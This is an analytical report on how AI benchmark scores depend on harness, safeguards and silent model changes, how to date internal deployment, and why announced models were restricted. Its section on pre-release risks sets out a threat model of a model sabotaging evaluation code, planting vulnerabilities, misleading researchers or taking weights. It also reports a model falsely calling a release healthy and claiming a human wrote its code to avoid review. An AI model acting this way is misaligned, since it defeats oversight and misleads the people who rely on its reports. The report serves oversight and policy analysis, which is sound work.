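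An assessor should ask the developer whether it trained a new base model, and write "unknown" if it won't answer. The answer helps explain where a change in behaviour may have come from. It doesn't show how large the change is, because further training on an old base model can alter it a great deal.

### One model under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards, which are enough to change their scores. Anthropic reported scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work at the command line.

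Part of the gap comes from the Opus models that take over when Fable's filters are triggered. In Anthropic's launch benchmarks, these were Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable got zero for any task the filters interrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably lowered Fable's results, but counting the interruptions is still the fairer way to describe what a Fable customer gets.

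The choice of name can reverse a ranking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of Fable 5.1's 55.8%, but Astra would have been three points behind Mythos 5.1. Fable is the right comparison if OpenAI tested Astra with its customer safeguards on, and Mythos if they were off. In its general note on its scores, OpenAI says only that it ran GPT models in its research environment or through the API, which doesn't establish whether the safeguards were on.

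Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos are very different products in cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber capability, its filters consistently triggered and passed the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and published cyber results only for Mythos. Yet OpenAI's comparison table lists a score of 30.4% under "Claude Fable 5.1" for ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and only a footnote attributes the score to Mythos. Someone who copied the table without its footnotes would credit Fable 5.1, the public product, with an ability that Anthropic's filters block.

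Safeguards can also leave a cell blank in a table of scores. OpenAI left Fable out of three life-science benchmarks because Fable refused most of the questions. The blanks show how the public version responds to those questions, but they don't measure how well the underlying model could answer them.

### Changes under an unchanged name

The best-known silent change to a model came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The name stayed GPT-4o throughout, so a score labelled "GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025" could refer to the model before or after the update.

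Developers can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. System prompts also affect safety. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on Claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so a test through the API without those instructions would produce different results.

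Some identifiers are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's chat-latest points developers to a model currently used in ChatGPT. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* defined it as the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, and by October OpenAI defined it as the latest model available to paying subscribers. OpenAI moved chat-latest to a new snapshot on 24 June and again on 7 October, so two tests of it a day apart could be tests of different models.

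Anthropic changed how Fable 5 responded to some requests soon after its launch in June but kept the name. At first, when a user asked for help with building highly capable AI, Anthropic weakened the model's answers without telling the user, by methods that included rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. After developers objected angrily, Anthropic switched to refusing such requests or passing them to a weaker model, and told the user in either case. A researcher who had measured Fable 5's skill at AI research in its first days would have been testing a deliberately impaired system and would have had no way of knowing it.

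Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology filters too, while keeping the model's name. The newer filters, also used for Fable 5.1, fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than the launch filters did. Anthropic's promise not to alter an existing model covers its weights and configuration but not the separate filters that screen requests, so a fixed identifier doesn't guarantee the same filters. A refusal rate measured in June may not hold in September, even if the model is the same.

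How a customer accesses the model also matters. GPT-5.5 launched on 23 April 2026 and reached the API the next day. In a note dated 24 April in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI said it had updated the system card to describe the additional safeguards that applied, so anyone relying on the first day's card would have missed them. GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differed slightly from the version of the same name in the API and Codex.

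### Four questions about a published score

A score is good evidence about a product if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Did the testers use the checkpoint that customers receive?
- Did they use a comparable harness, meaning the software around the model during a test, with its tools, memory, prompts and limits?
- Did they use the effort setting that customers use?
- Did they leave on the safeguards that customers face?

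A score can still be useful when the tested system differs from the released one. Tests of dangerous capability, for example, leave safeguards off on purpose. But such a score measures something other than the released system's behavior, and anyone who cites it should explain what.

Comparing two models also requires using the same test. Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while OpenAI reported 70.2% for the same model. OpenAI used the official settings on a subset of tasks that work without the internet, while Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. Anthropic's figure also includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Under strict marking, Opus 5 scored 39.6%.

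Small differences between scores for the same model may be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing, the public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 21.4%, and Anthropic got 24.7% when it repeated the test. The standard error, a measure of how much a result would vary by chance, is about four points, so the two scores are consistent.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline results for the day Astra launched, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, produced both with the same model on the same semi-private set of games.

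The harnesses differ in what information they carry forward for the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

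| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points in the first column and by about three in the second. Changing the harness adds 80 points at low effort and 36 at max, so no fixed correction can convert a score from one harness to the other. The better results also cost less, with the 99.9% run at about $19,000 and the 62.7% run at about $26,000.

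The "none" row may not show how Astra performs without reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses the row as its most striking evidence, because Astra with reasoning effort listed as "none" in one harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the other by 34 points. But OpenAI's developer guide states that Astra does not support "none", so the testers may have left the setting blank and the model used its default. In the Standard harness, the score and cost for "none" are close to those for medium and well above those for low, which would be odd for a model that wasn't reasoning. The case that the harness matters is just as strong without this row.

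OpenAI had shown the same effect on an older model a few weeks before. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders write that they were surprised by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

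OpenAI's launch table for Astra then mixed the two kinds of score. It put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness, and the comparison spread widely without the footnote. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain, but about eightfold rather than nearly thirteenfold. The nearest available figure for Sol with the better memory settings is the 38.3%, but it comes from the public games, on which Sol also scored higher in the official harness.

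Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, a result OpenAI described at launch as reaching human parity. The result comes from the Provider Adapter run at max effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run at high effort.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare developers, since every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter is closer to ordinary use of Astra, because OpenAI turns on both memory features in ChatGPT and Codex. A customer who builds a product on the API without those features may get results closer to the lower score. An assessor who wants to find the upper limit of what the model can do may need more than either harness. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planning tools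 for individual games.

### Astra's cyber scores and the version on sale

OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with its production safeguards switched off. On ExploitGym, Astra completed 42.4% of tasks, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

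The version that went on sale on 3 September reviewed code for security problems and fixed them. It refused more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that shows that a flaw is real). Since ExploitGym consists of writing exploits, a customer who ran it on the launch version would probably have seen mostly refusals. The 42.4% score is therefore a guide to the harm that could follow if someone defeated the safeguards, rather than to what an ordinary subscriber could do.

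Even the second kind of evidence goes out of date. OpenAI planned to loosen safeguards within weeks for cyber defenders in its Daybreak access programme, so that they could check exploits and analyse malicious software. A refusal rate for Astra therefore needs a date and an access level.

The limits on a test can distort comparisons between models as much as the safeguards do. On the set of 20 recent flaws that OpenAI assembled to rule out memorised answers, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%, a ratio of seven to one. According to a footnote, Sol scored low because of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and it reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits, which reduces the ratio to a little over three to one. OpenAI also removed the usual six-hour time limit on ExploitGym for both models, which it thinks made little difference because its models work fast. Anthropic's own results for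 Mythos 5.1 used time limits of two and six hours.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. For the original ExploitBench, Anthropic reports the average number of steps towards a full attack that the model completed, the percentage of available steps it completed, and the number of full attacks it completed. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 of 16 steps when left to work uninterrupted. Across all its runs, including those in which the harness prompted it to keep trying, it completed the full attack in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. That figure is comparable to Astra's 100% only if both percentages count full attacks.

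### o3 as previewed and as released

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, then its most advanced reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 four months later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% on the same benchmark at low effort and 53% at medium effort.

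OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. The public model accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers also couldn't get the amount of computing power the preview had used. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but did not train the released model on it directly. With so many changes, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall in score.

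The label "low" meant a run within a $10,000 computing budget for the preview, but for the released model it was one of three effort settings that a customer could choose. Matching the preview's 75.7% with the released model's 41% because both are labeled "low" would therefore be a mistake.

The score for the released model's high setting is also misleading. The model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which is close to the preview's best result, but the puzzles it finished first tended to be the easy ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard. It did count missing answers as wrong for the medium setting, which failed to return seven, so the true figure for medium could be as high as 60%, still well below the preview's score.

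A similar gap appeared in mathematics. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reported at the time that the preview had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, from 2% to 25%. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and that its own test used a newer version of the problem set. The 25% may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested in December, but customers never received that system.

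### Llama 4 on LMArena

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which placed Llama 4 Maverick second on the site. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that Meta offered for download. LMArena said that Meta had customised the entry to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when the site added it.

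Unlike the o3 preview, the Llama entry appeared at the same time as the public model and under nearly the same name, so readers had good reason to assume that the rating applied to the version they could download. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but, as with Astra's harness, the disclosure helped little once people quoted the rating without it.

### What to record

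For any model under review, an assessor should write down:

- the product name and tier, the exact API identifier, and whether that identifier is fixed or can move
- the date of the test and the product or interface used, including any system prompt
- the checkpoint, and whether the developer confirms that it is the released one
- the base model, if known, and the knowledge cutoff
- the effort setting and any limits on time, turns or computing power
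- the harness and its version, with its tools and its handling of memory
- the safeguards in force, the access level, and any model that answers in place of the named one
- the benchmark's version, task set and scoring rule, with the treatment of refusals and missing answers
- the date of the system card consulted, and the date on which the developer will withdraw the snapshot

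## Dating a model's path from internal use to public release

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before anyone outside the company can test it. The internal gap is the number of days from first internal deployment to general availability. The start is much harder to date than the end because companies announce their releases but rarely say when their staff began using a model. Of the five recent models examined below, only Claude Mythos Preview has an exact start date, and Anthropic decided not to make that model generally available.

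### Where the dates come from

The system card is the first place to look for the date internal use began, because only the developer was there to record it. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview card that staff received a first early version on 24 February 2026. Developers rarely give such a precise date. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclosed the stages of a model's release, which can include internal deployment, trusted outside testers and a launch in selected products or countries. Without dates for those stages, nobody can calculate the gaps between them.

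Company posts often give dates for training rather than internal use. For example, OpenAI dated a training restart to 28 August, but that can't be when internal use of GPT-6 Astra began, because the run was for later versions and training a model isn't the same as using it for work.

Press reports are most useful for the later stages, which customers can see. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* gives 3 September as the date the first cybersecurity customers got access, but gives no date for the wider rollout, which excluded the free and cheapest plans.

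Court filings, official investigations and testimony to legislatures can reveal dates that a company never published. Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI in late August over the Hugging Face break-in, which could make internal logs public. Such records tend to appear long after a release and cover only the models in dispute.

A knowledge cutoff can set an upper limit on how long staff used a model before its release. Fable 5.1 has a June cutoff, so staff could have used a version trained on June data for at most 92 days before release. They may have used an earlier checkpoint, without that data, for longer.

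### Computing the gap

The calculation is a subtraction:

internal gap = date of general availability − date of first internal deployment

If the developer announces the model before opening it to everyone, the gap has two parts:

internal gap = days of internal use before the announcement + announcement gap

For Mythos Preview, the first part lasted 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April, when Anthropic published the card and gave the model to a group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The second part has no end date, so the model's entry should be "at least 42 days as of 7 April, still open".

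The best date for the start of real work with the model is 24 February, when staff received an early version. However, most results in the card come from the final snapshot, which must have been in use for a shorter time. A few people had probably tried the model before 24 February, since Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before "widespread" internal use.

The public later got a comparable model, Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the underlying model its most capable yet, though only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Fable's filters blocked much of the cyber and biology work. Outside those fields, 105 days is a fair estimate of how long Anthropic's staff had this level of capability before the public did, but it isn't the time from internal use to public release for either model.

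Sources give less detail about other recent models. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes passages from three system cards that confirm internal use before release but don't date it. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz summarises the internal deployment section of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card. He reports that OpenAI had been using the model in-house under controls similar to those for customers, but he gives no start date.

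| Model | Evidence of internal use | General availability | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Several snapshots in use late in training | 5 February 2026 | Above zero, length unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in use from 24 February 2026 | None | At least 42 days on 7 April, still open |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | "Substantially" in use before release | 16 April 2026 | Above zero, length unknown |
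| GPT-5.5 | Pre-final version in use | 23 April 2026 | Above zero, length unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | In use under controls | 17 November 2026 | Above zero, length unknown |

The Opus 4.6 passage shows why a single start date for internal use can mislead. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". A few researchers trying a rough snapshot is a much smaller event than a whole company relying on a nearly finished model. An assessor should ask for both the date staff first used the model for real work and the date the whole company got access.

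A developer may name only the month when staff began using a model. If that month is March and the model became generally available on 16 April, the gap is between 16 and 46 days. The assessor should record that range, because a midpoint of 31 days would look more precise than the evidence allows.

### GPT-4's six months

The best-known gap between internal use and public release is GPT-4's. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released the model in March 2023. Pistillo cites GPT-4's system card for a slightly different claim, that the model was available inside the company for six months.

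Both can be true, but safety testing counts as internal deployment only if staff were also using the model for their work. The six months are therefore good evidence of how long OpenAI held back a working model, but weaker evidence of how long staff used it before release.

GPT-4's six months ended in public release, while Mythos Preview's six weeks ended in access for selected partners, so the two periods do not show that developers now release models four times as fast. Six months would, however, be a long delay for a developer today. At OpenAI's average of 57 days between flagships in 2026, it would span about three releases.

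### The models that nobody can date

Outsiders can date internal use only for models that a developer later disclosed. Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the company's risk report from that month discussed nothing more capable than Opus 4.6. In early March, even a careful observer would have had no record of the new model. If Anthropic had then abandoned it without mentioning it, outsiders might never have known it existed.

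When outsiders know about a model but can't yet buy it, the gap between internal use and public release is at least as long as the time since internal use began, but its final length is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example if OpenAI's staff used it for work. OpenAI held it back in late September, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and it may never have a release date.

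Leaving out unreleased models makes the average gap look too short. Suppose a developer starts using four models internally on the same day, releases three after 30, 60 and 90 days, and still hasn't released the fourth on day 300. The mean gap for the three released models is 60 days. Counting the fourth at 300 days raises the mean to 120, which is a minimum because the fourth model's gap is still growing. The median is more robust. With all four models included, it is 75 days and will stay there however long the fourth remains unreleased.

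The same problem can create a false trend. If staff first used a model on 1 October and it reached the public by 1 December, its gap is at most 61 days. October models with longer gaps aren't out yet, so the latest releases seem to have spent less time in-house. One remedy is to group models by the date internal use began and calculate the share of each group that reached the public within, say, 90 days. This requires a list of every model that entered internal use, which no developer's system cards provide because developers usually publish a card at release.

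### Two definitions of internal deployment

The length of the period also depends on what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues count a system only while its developer has exclusive use of it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that condition and count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

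| Case | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview before 7 April | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview once partners had access | No | Yes |
| Mythos 5 after release, when used to build safety evaluations | No | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI held it back | If staff can still use it | If staff use it for such tasks |
| An unreleased model that only drafts contracts for the legal department | Yes | No |
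| A public model that only answers staff questions about holidays | No | No |

The choice of definition affects when internal deployment of GPT-6.2 Sol ends. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many employees use Sol as their default model for technical and non-technical tasks. Under the exclusive definition, its internal deployment ended on 17 November, when customers got it, but under the other definition it continues as long as any of those technical tasks are privileged.

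It can also be unclear when exclusive use ends. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, for evaluation. On a strict reading, exclusive use ended when the first of them used the model. Pistillo quotes another definition, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that avoids this problem by allowing for a few external experts.

Charnock and colleagues argue that most public concerns, such as how much freedom a company gives a model, who supervises it and how much research it does, apply equally whether or not outsiders can use the model too. They would call a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model" and study its particular risks separately.

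Their definition is better for oversight, because a model that could sabotage a training run the day before launch could still do so the day after, and a rule that stopped applying at launch would miss it. But their definition can't mark the period when outsiders are unable to test the model themselves, which the internal gap is meant to measure. An assessor needs to know both when privileged use began and when independent testing became possible.

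### What can go wrong before release

Sabotage by the model is the risk most closely tied to internal use. In the GPT-6.2 Astra card, as quoted on thezvi, OpenAI describes how a model could alter evaluation code, generate unsuitable training data, plant vulnerabilities in research software or mislead researchers about experiments. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and, if it passed automated checks and human review, could compromise the safety measures of later models. OpenAI also considers a model that obtains credentials or model weights and runs without authorisation.

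These are scenarios, but milder forms of the behaviour have already occurred. Anthropic listed examples among the shortcomings of Mythos 5 in June. In one case, the model reported a production release as healthy without verifying it sufficiently. In another, to avoid a second review, it tried to claim that a person had written its code.

Mythos Preview shows that a short check can miss concerning behaviour. Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems, and the model passed. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on networked systems, which were hard to reproduce in a test. It was also giving the model more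 freedom. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Mythos Preview system card that staff often used the model with "less frequent human-interaction" than earlier ones.

Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved. That is reassuring for Anthropic's partners, but it means the company's own systems were exposed to the worst versions. Assessing only the final configuration would miss that exposure.

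A second risk is that someone steals the weights of an unreleased model, which outsiders have had no chance to study. Charnock and colleagues point out that the danger of misuse would be especially hard to judge, because few people would know what the model can do.

Faster research also begins before release, though it is harder to classify as a harm. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release. How a company uses its best model internally affects which models the public gets next and when. Criticism of visible problems in a public product often leads the company to improve it, but Kwon and Casper note that internal use faces no such pressure.

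The size of the effect is uncertain. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Mythos Preview raised staff productivity fourfold on average. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Stix and colleagues worry that a company whose models improve each other in private could accumulate economic and political power before governments noticed.

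### What developers could disclose

Stix and colleagues recommended that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. If dated, the card would show when internal use began. They also proposed testing for scheming before internal use, tiered access for staff, and two bodies inside the company to supervise internal deployment.

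Charnock and colleagues are more specific about the contents of a report, considering four kinds of information and the drawbacks developers might raise.

| Information | Examples | Cost to the developer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; benchmark scores; share of internal computing | Reveals strategy, may prompt rivals to race, and takes effort to measure | Tell regulators first and publish later; give summaries; report scores at major updates or every 90 days |
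| Usage | Tasks; hours without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes that an expert reviews | Exposes working methods and may attract criticism | Publish an outline and give details to trusted third parties |
| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the monitors; misalignment scores | Could help attackers or a misaligned model evade the monitors | Publish training methods and keep details of monitors in secure channels |
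| Governance | Prohibited uses; staff access; planned responses to bad behaviour | May reveal weak procedures and discourage self-criticism | Allow confidential outside reviews |

If developers can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four disclosures first:

- which concerning behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
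- what safety measures apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods

The replies are strongest on trade secrets, where there are precedents. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, so a company can evidently let an outsider examine sensitive systems. The replies are weaker on reputation, because Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. They argue that a company is still better off finding its problems early.

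Charnock and colleagues prefer regular standalone reports to a section in each system card, because a card covers only the model being released. Regular reports could also include models that never reach the public, which would ease the sampling problem. The proposal would not quite make the gap between internal use and public release measurable, because Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted, but gave both questions a lower priority. Adding the date each model was first used internally would take a developer very little work.

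They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. If reports came only every 90 days, a 42-day period between first internal use and announcement, like Mythos Preview's, would have a 47% chance of including a reporting date, so the model would probably be announced before it appeared in any report. Much therefore depends on who decides whether a change is significant, which under this proposal is the developer.

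Verification is the largest weakness, as the paper acknowledges. It argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That deters them only if someone eventually learns the truth. Direct access is a better safeguard, and METR has shown that it's possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a report in May 2026. The paper doesn't estimate how much staff time reporting would take, though it expects most of the effort to come at the start. Large developers owe California quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, so some of the material should already exist.

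### Whether research-capable models will stay internal

The gap between internal use and public release will matter more if companies stop releasing their best research models. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Of all 25, 17 expected advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

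These proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole, and the participants' reasons are more informative. The interviewers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviewers also used Claude to help sort the answers into categories.

Participants raised protecting a competitive advantage as a reason to keep a model internal in 12 interviews. In ten, they said that computing power is scarce and that a company may earn more by using it for research than for serving customers. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Concern about others copying or misusing the technology came up in six interviews. As reasons against secrecy, participants raised companies' need for revenue and investment, which are hard to attract with a secret product, in ten interviews,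 and the possibility that governments would intervene in seven.

The record since then doesn't fully fit either prediction. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public even though the model had reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters for requests about building frontier language models. Meanwhile, its own staff used Mythos 5, the same underlying model, to study ways of steering models and to strengthen an evaluation pipeline. The gap between internal and public use of that model closed on 9 June for most purposes, but not for frontier AI development.

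## Systems announced but limited, delayed or never released

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each made customers wait for a model they had already announced or planned, and each has a recent model that never reached the general public. Their reasons included dangerous capabilities, bad behaviour in testing, government pressure and, in one case, apparently a change of plan. Because the reasons vary, an unreleased model is not evidence of caution unless the reason is known.

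### Reading an announcement

A system described as "released" or "launched" may not be widely available. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported on 4 September that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, but explained that only a limited set of organisations could use it so far. To judge access, a reader needs to know who can use the system today, under what conditions, who decided to restrict it, and what would end the restriction.

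When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it opened the model to members of its Fairwind programme for cyber defenders. Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams, and forbids members to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reported that thousands of Google employees were already using the model. Public models can carry conditions too, such as Anthropic's default policy of keeping Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

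It often takes a second source to establish who decided to limit a release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and that it had shared their participation with the government. This leaves open whether officials approved the partners or only saw a list. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites a staff memo, first reported by The Information, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's announcement also gives the company's own reason for a phased release, which is that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and someone who read only that passage would have thought the delay was the company's choice.

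A developer may tie the end of a restriction to a date or a condition, or may not plan to end it. OpenAI promised to open GPT-5.6 to everyone "in the coming weeks". Google gave no date for Argon but said that paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next. Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards.

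A condition is most useful when outsiders can tell whether the developer has met it. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. One week later it released Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. Anthropic may have finished the work that week or accepted safeguards that fell short of its earlier standard, but it had published no test that would show which.

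### The announcement gap

The announcement gap is the number of days from public announcement to general availability:

announcement gap = date of general availability − date of public announcement

| System | Announced, 2026 | Generally available | Gap (days) | Reason for the limit or delay | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Never | No end planned | Anthropic feared misuse of its hacking ability | Mythos 5 and later versions have succeeded it |
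| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 June | 0, then offline 12 June to 1 July | US export controls | Back in service; Fable 5.2 is the newest version |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Never | No end planned | Looser safeguards than Fable 5; export controls also applied | Approved organisations can use its successor, Mythos 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | US government request | Released |
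| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Within days | A few | OpenAI opened access in stages because of cyber risk | Released, with some cyber functions for approved defenders only |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Date not established | Never | None | Google moved on to Argon | Cancelled |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September, as held back | Never | None | Poor results on staying within authorised limits | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
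| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 | Google was testing and refining safeguards | Released, with a less restricted version for approved defenders |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 | Google was collecting feedback and strengthening safeguards | Released |

Three of these gaps are 13 days long, although the government asked for one and Google chose the other two. With so few cases, the match is probably a coincidence. Argon's gap is uncertain by a day or so. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* dates the wider release to Tuesday 13 October, while The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* dates it to the next day. Thirteen days is less than half the four weeks assumed earlier for a full outside assessment.

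The start of the gap can also be debatable. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, but it had announced earlier that week that the model met its Critical cybersecurity threshold, according to Asianet Newsable. Counting from that announcement would lengthen the gap by a couple of days. The launch date is better for comparing models because that is when the developer presented the product and its terms of access.

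The gap between announcement and deployment doesn't include delays before the announcement or suspensions after release. Standart reported that security work delayed Astra over the summer, before its launch was announced. Fable 5 has a gap of zero, but customers lost access to it for almost three weeks soon after its release. Any judgement of how cautiously a developer acted should therefore consider earlier postponements and later suspensions as well as the gap.

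### Mythos Preview and the wait for a public equivalent

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 partners instead of selling it, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The partners were part of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic could therefore have chosen not to impose the best-known voluntary restriction of 2026 without breaking that policy.

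In early May, thezvi reported in *AI #167* that the White House had vetoed an expansion of access to Mythos. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. The new group included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

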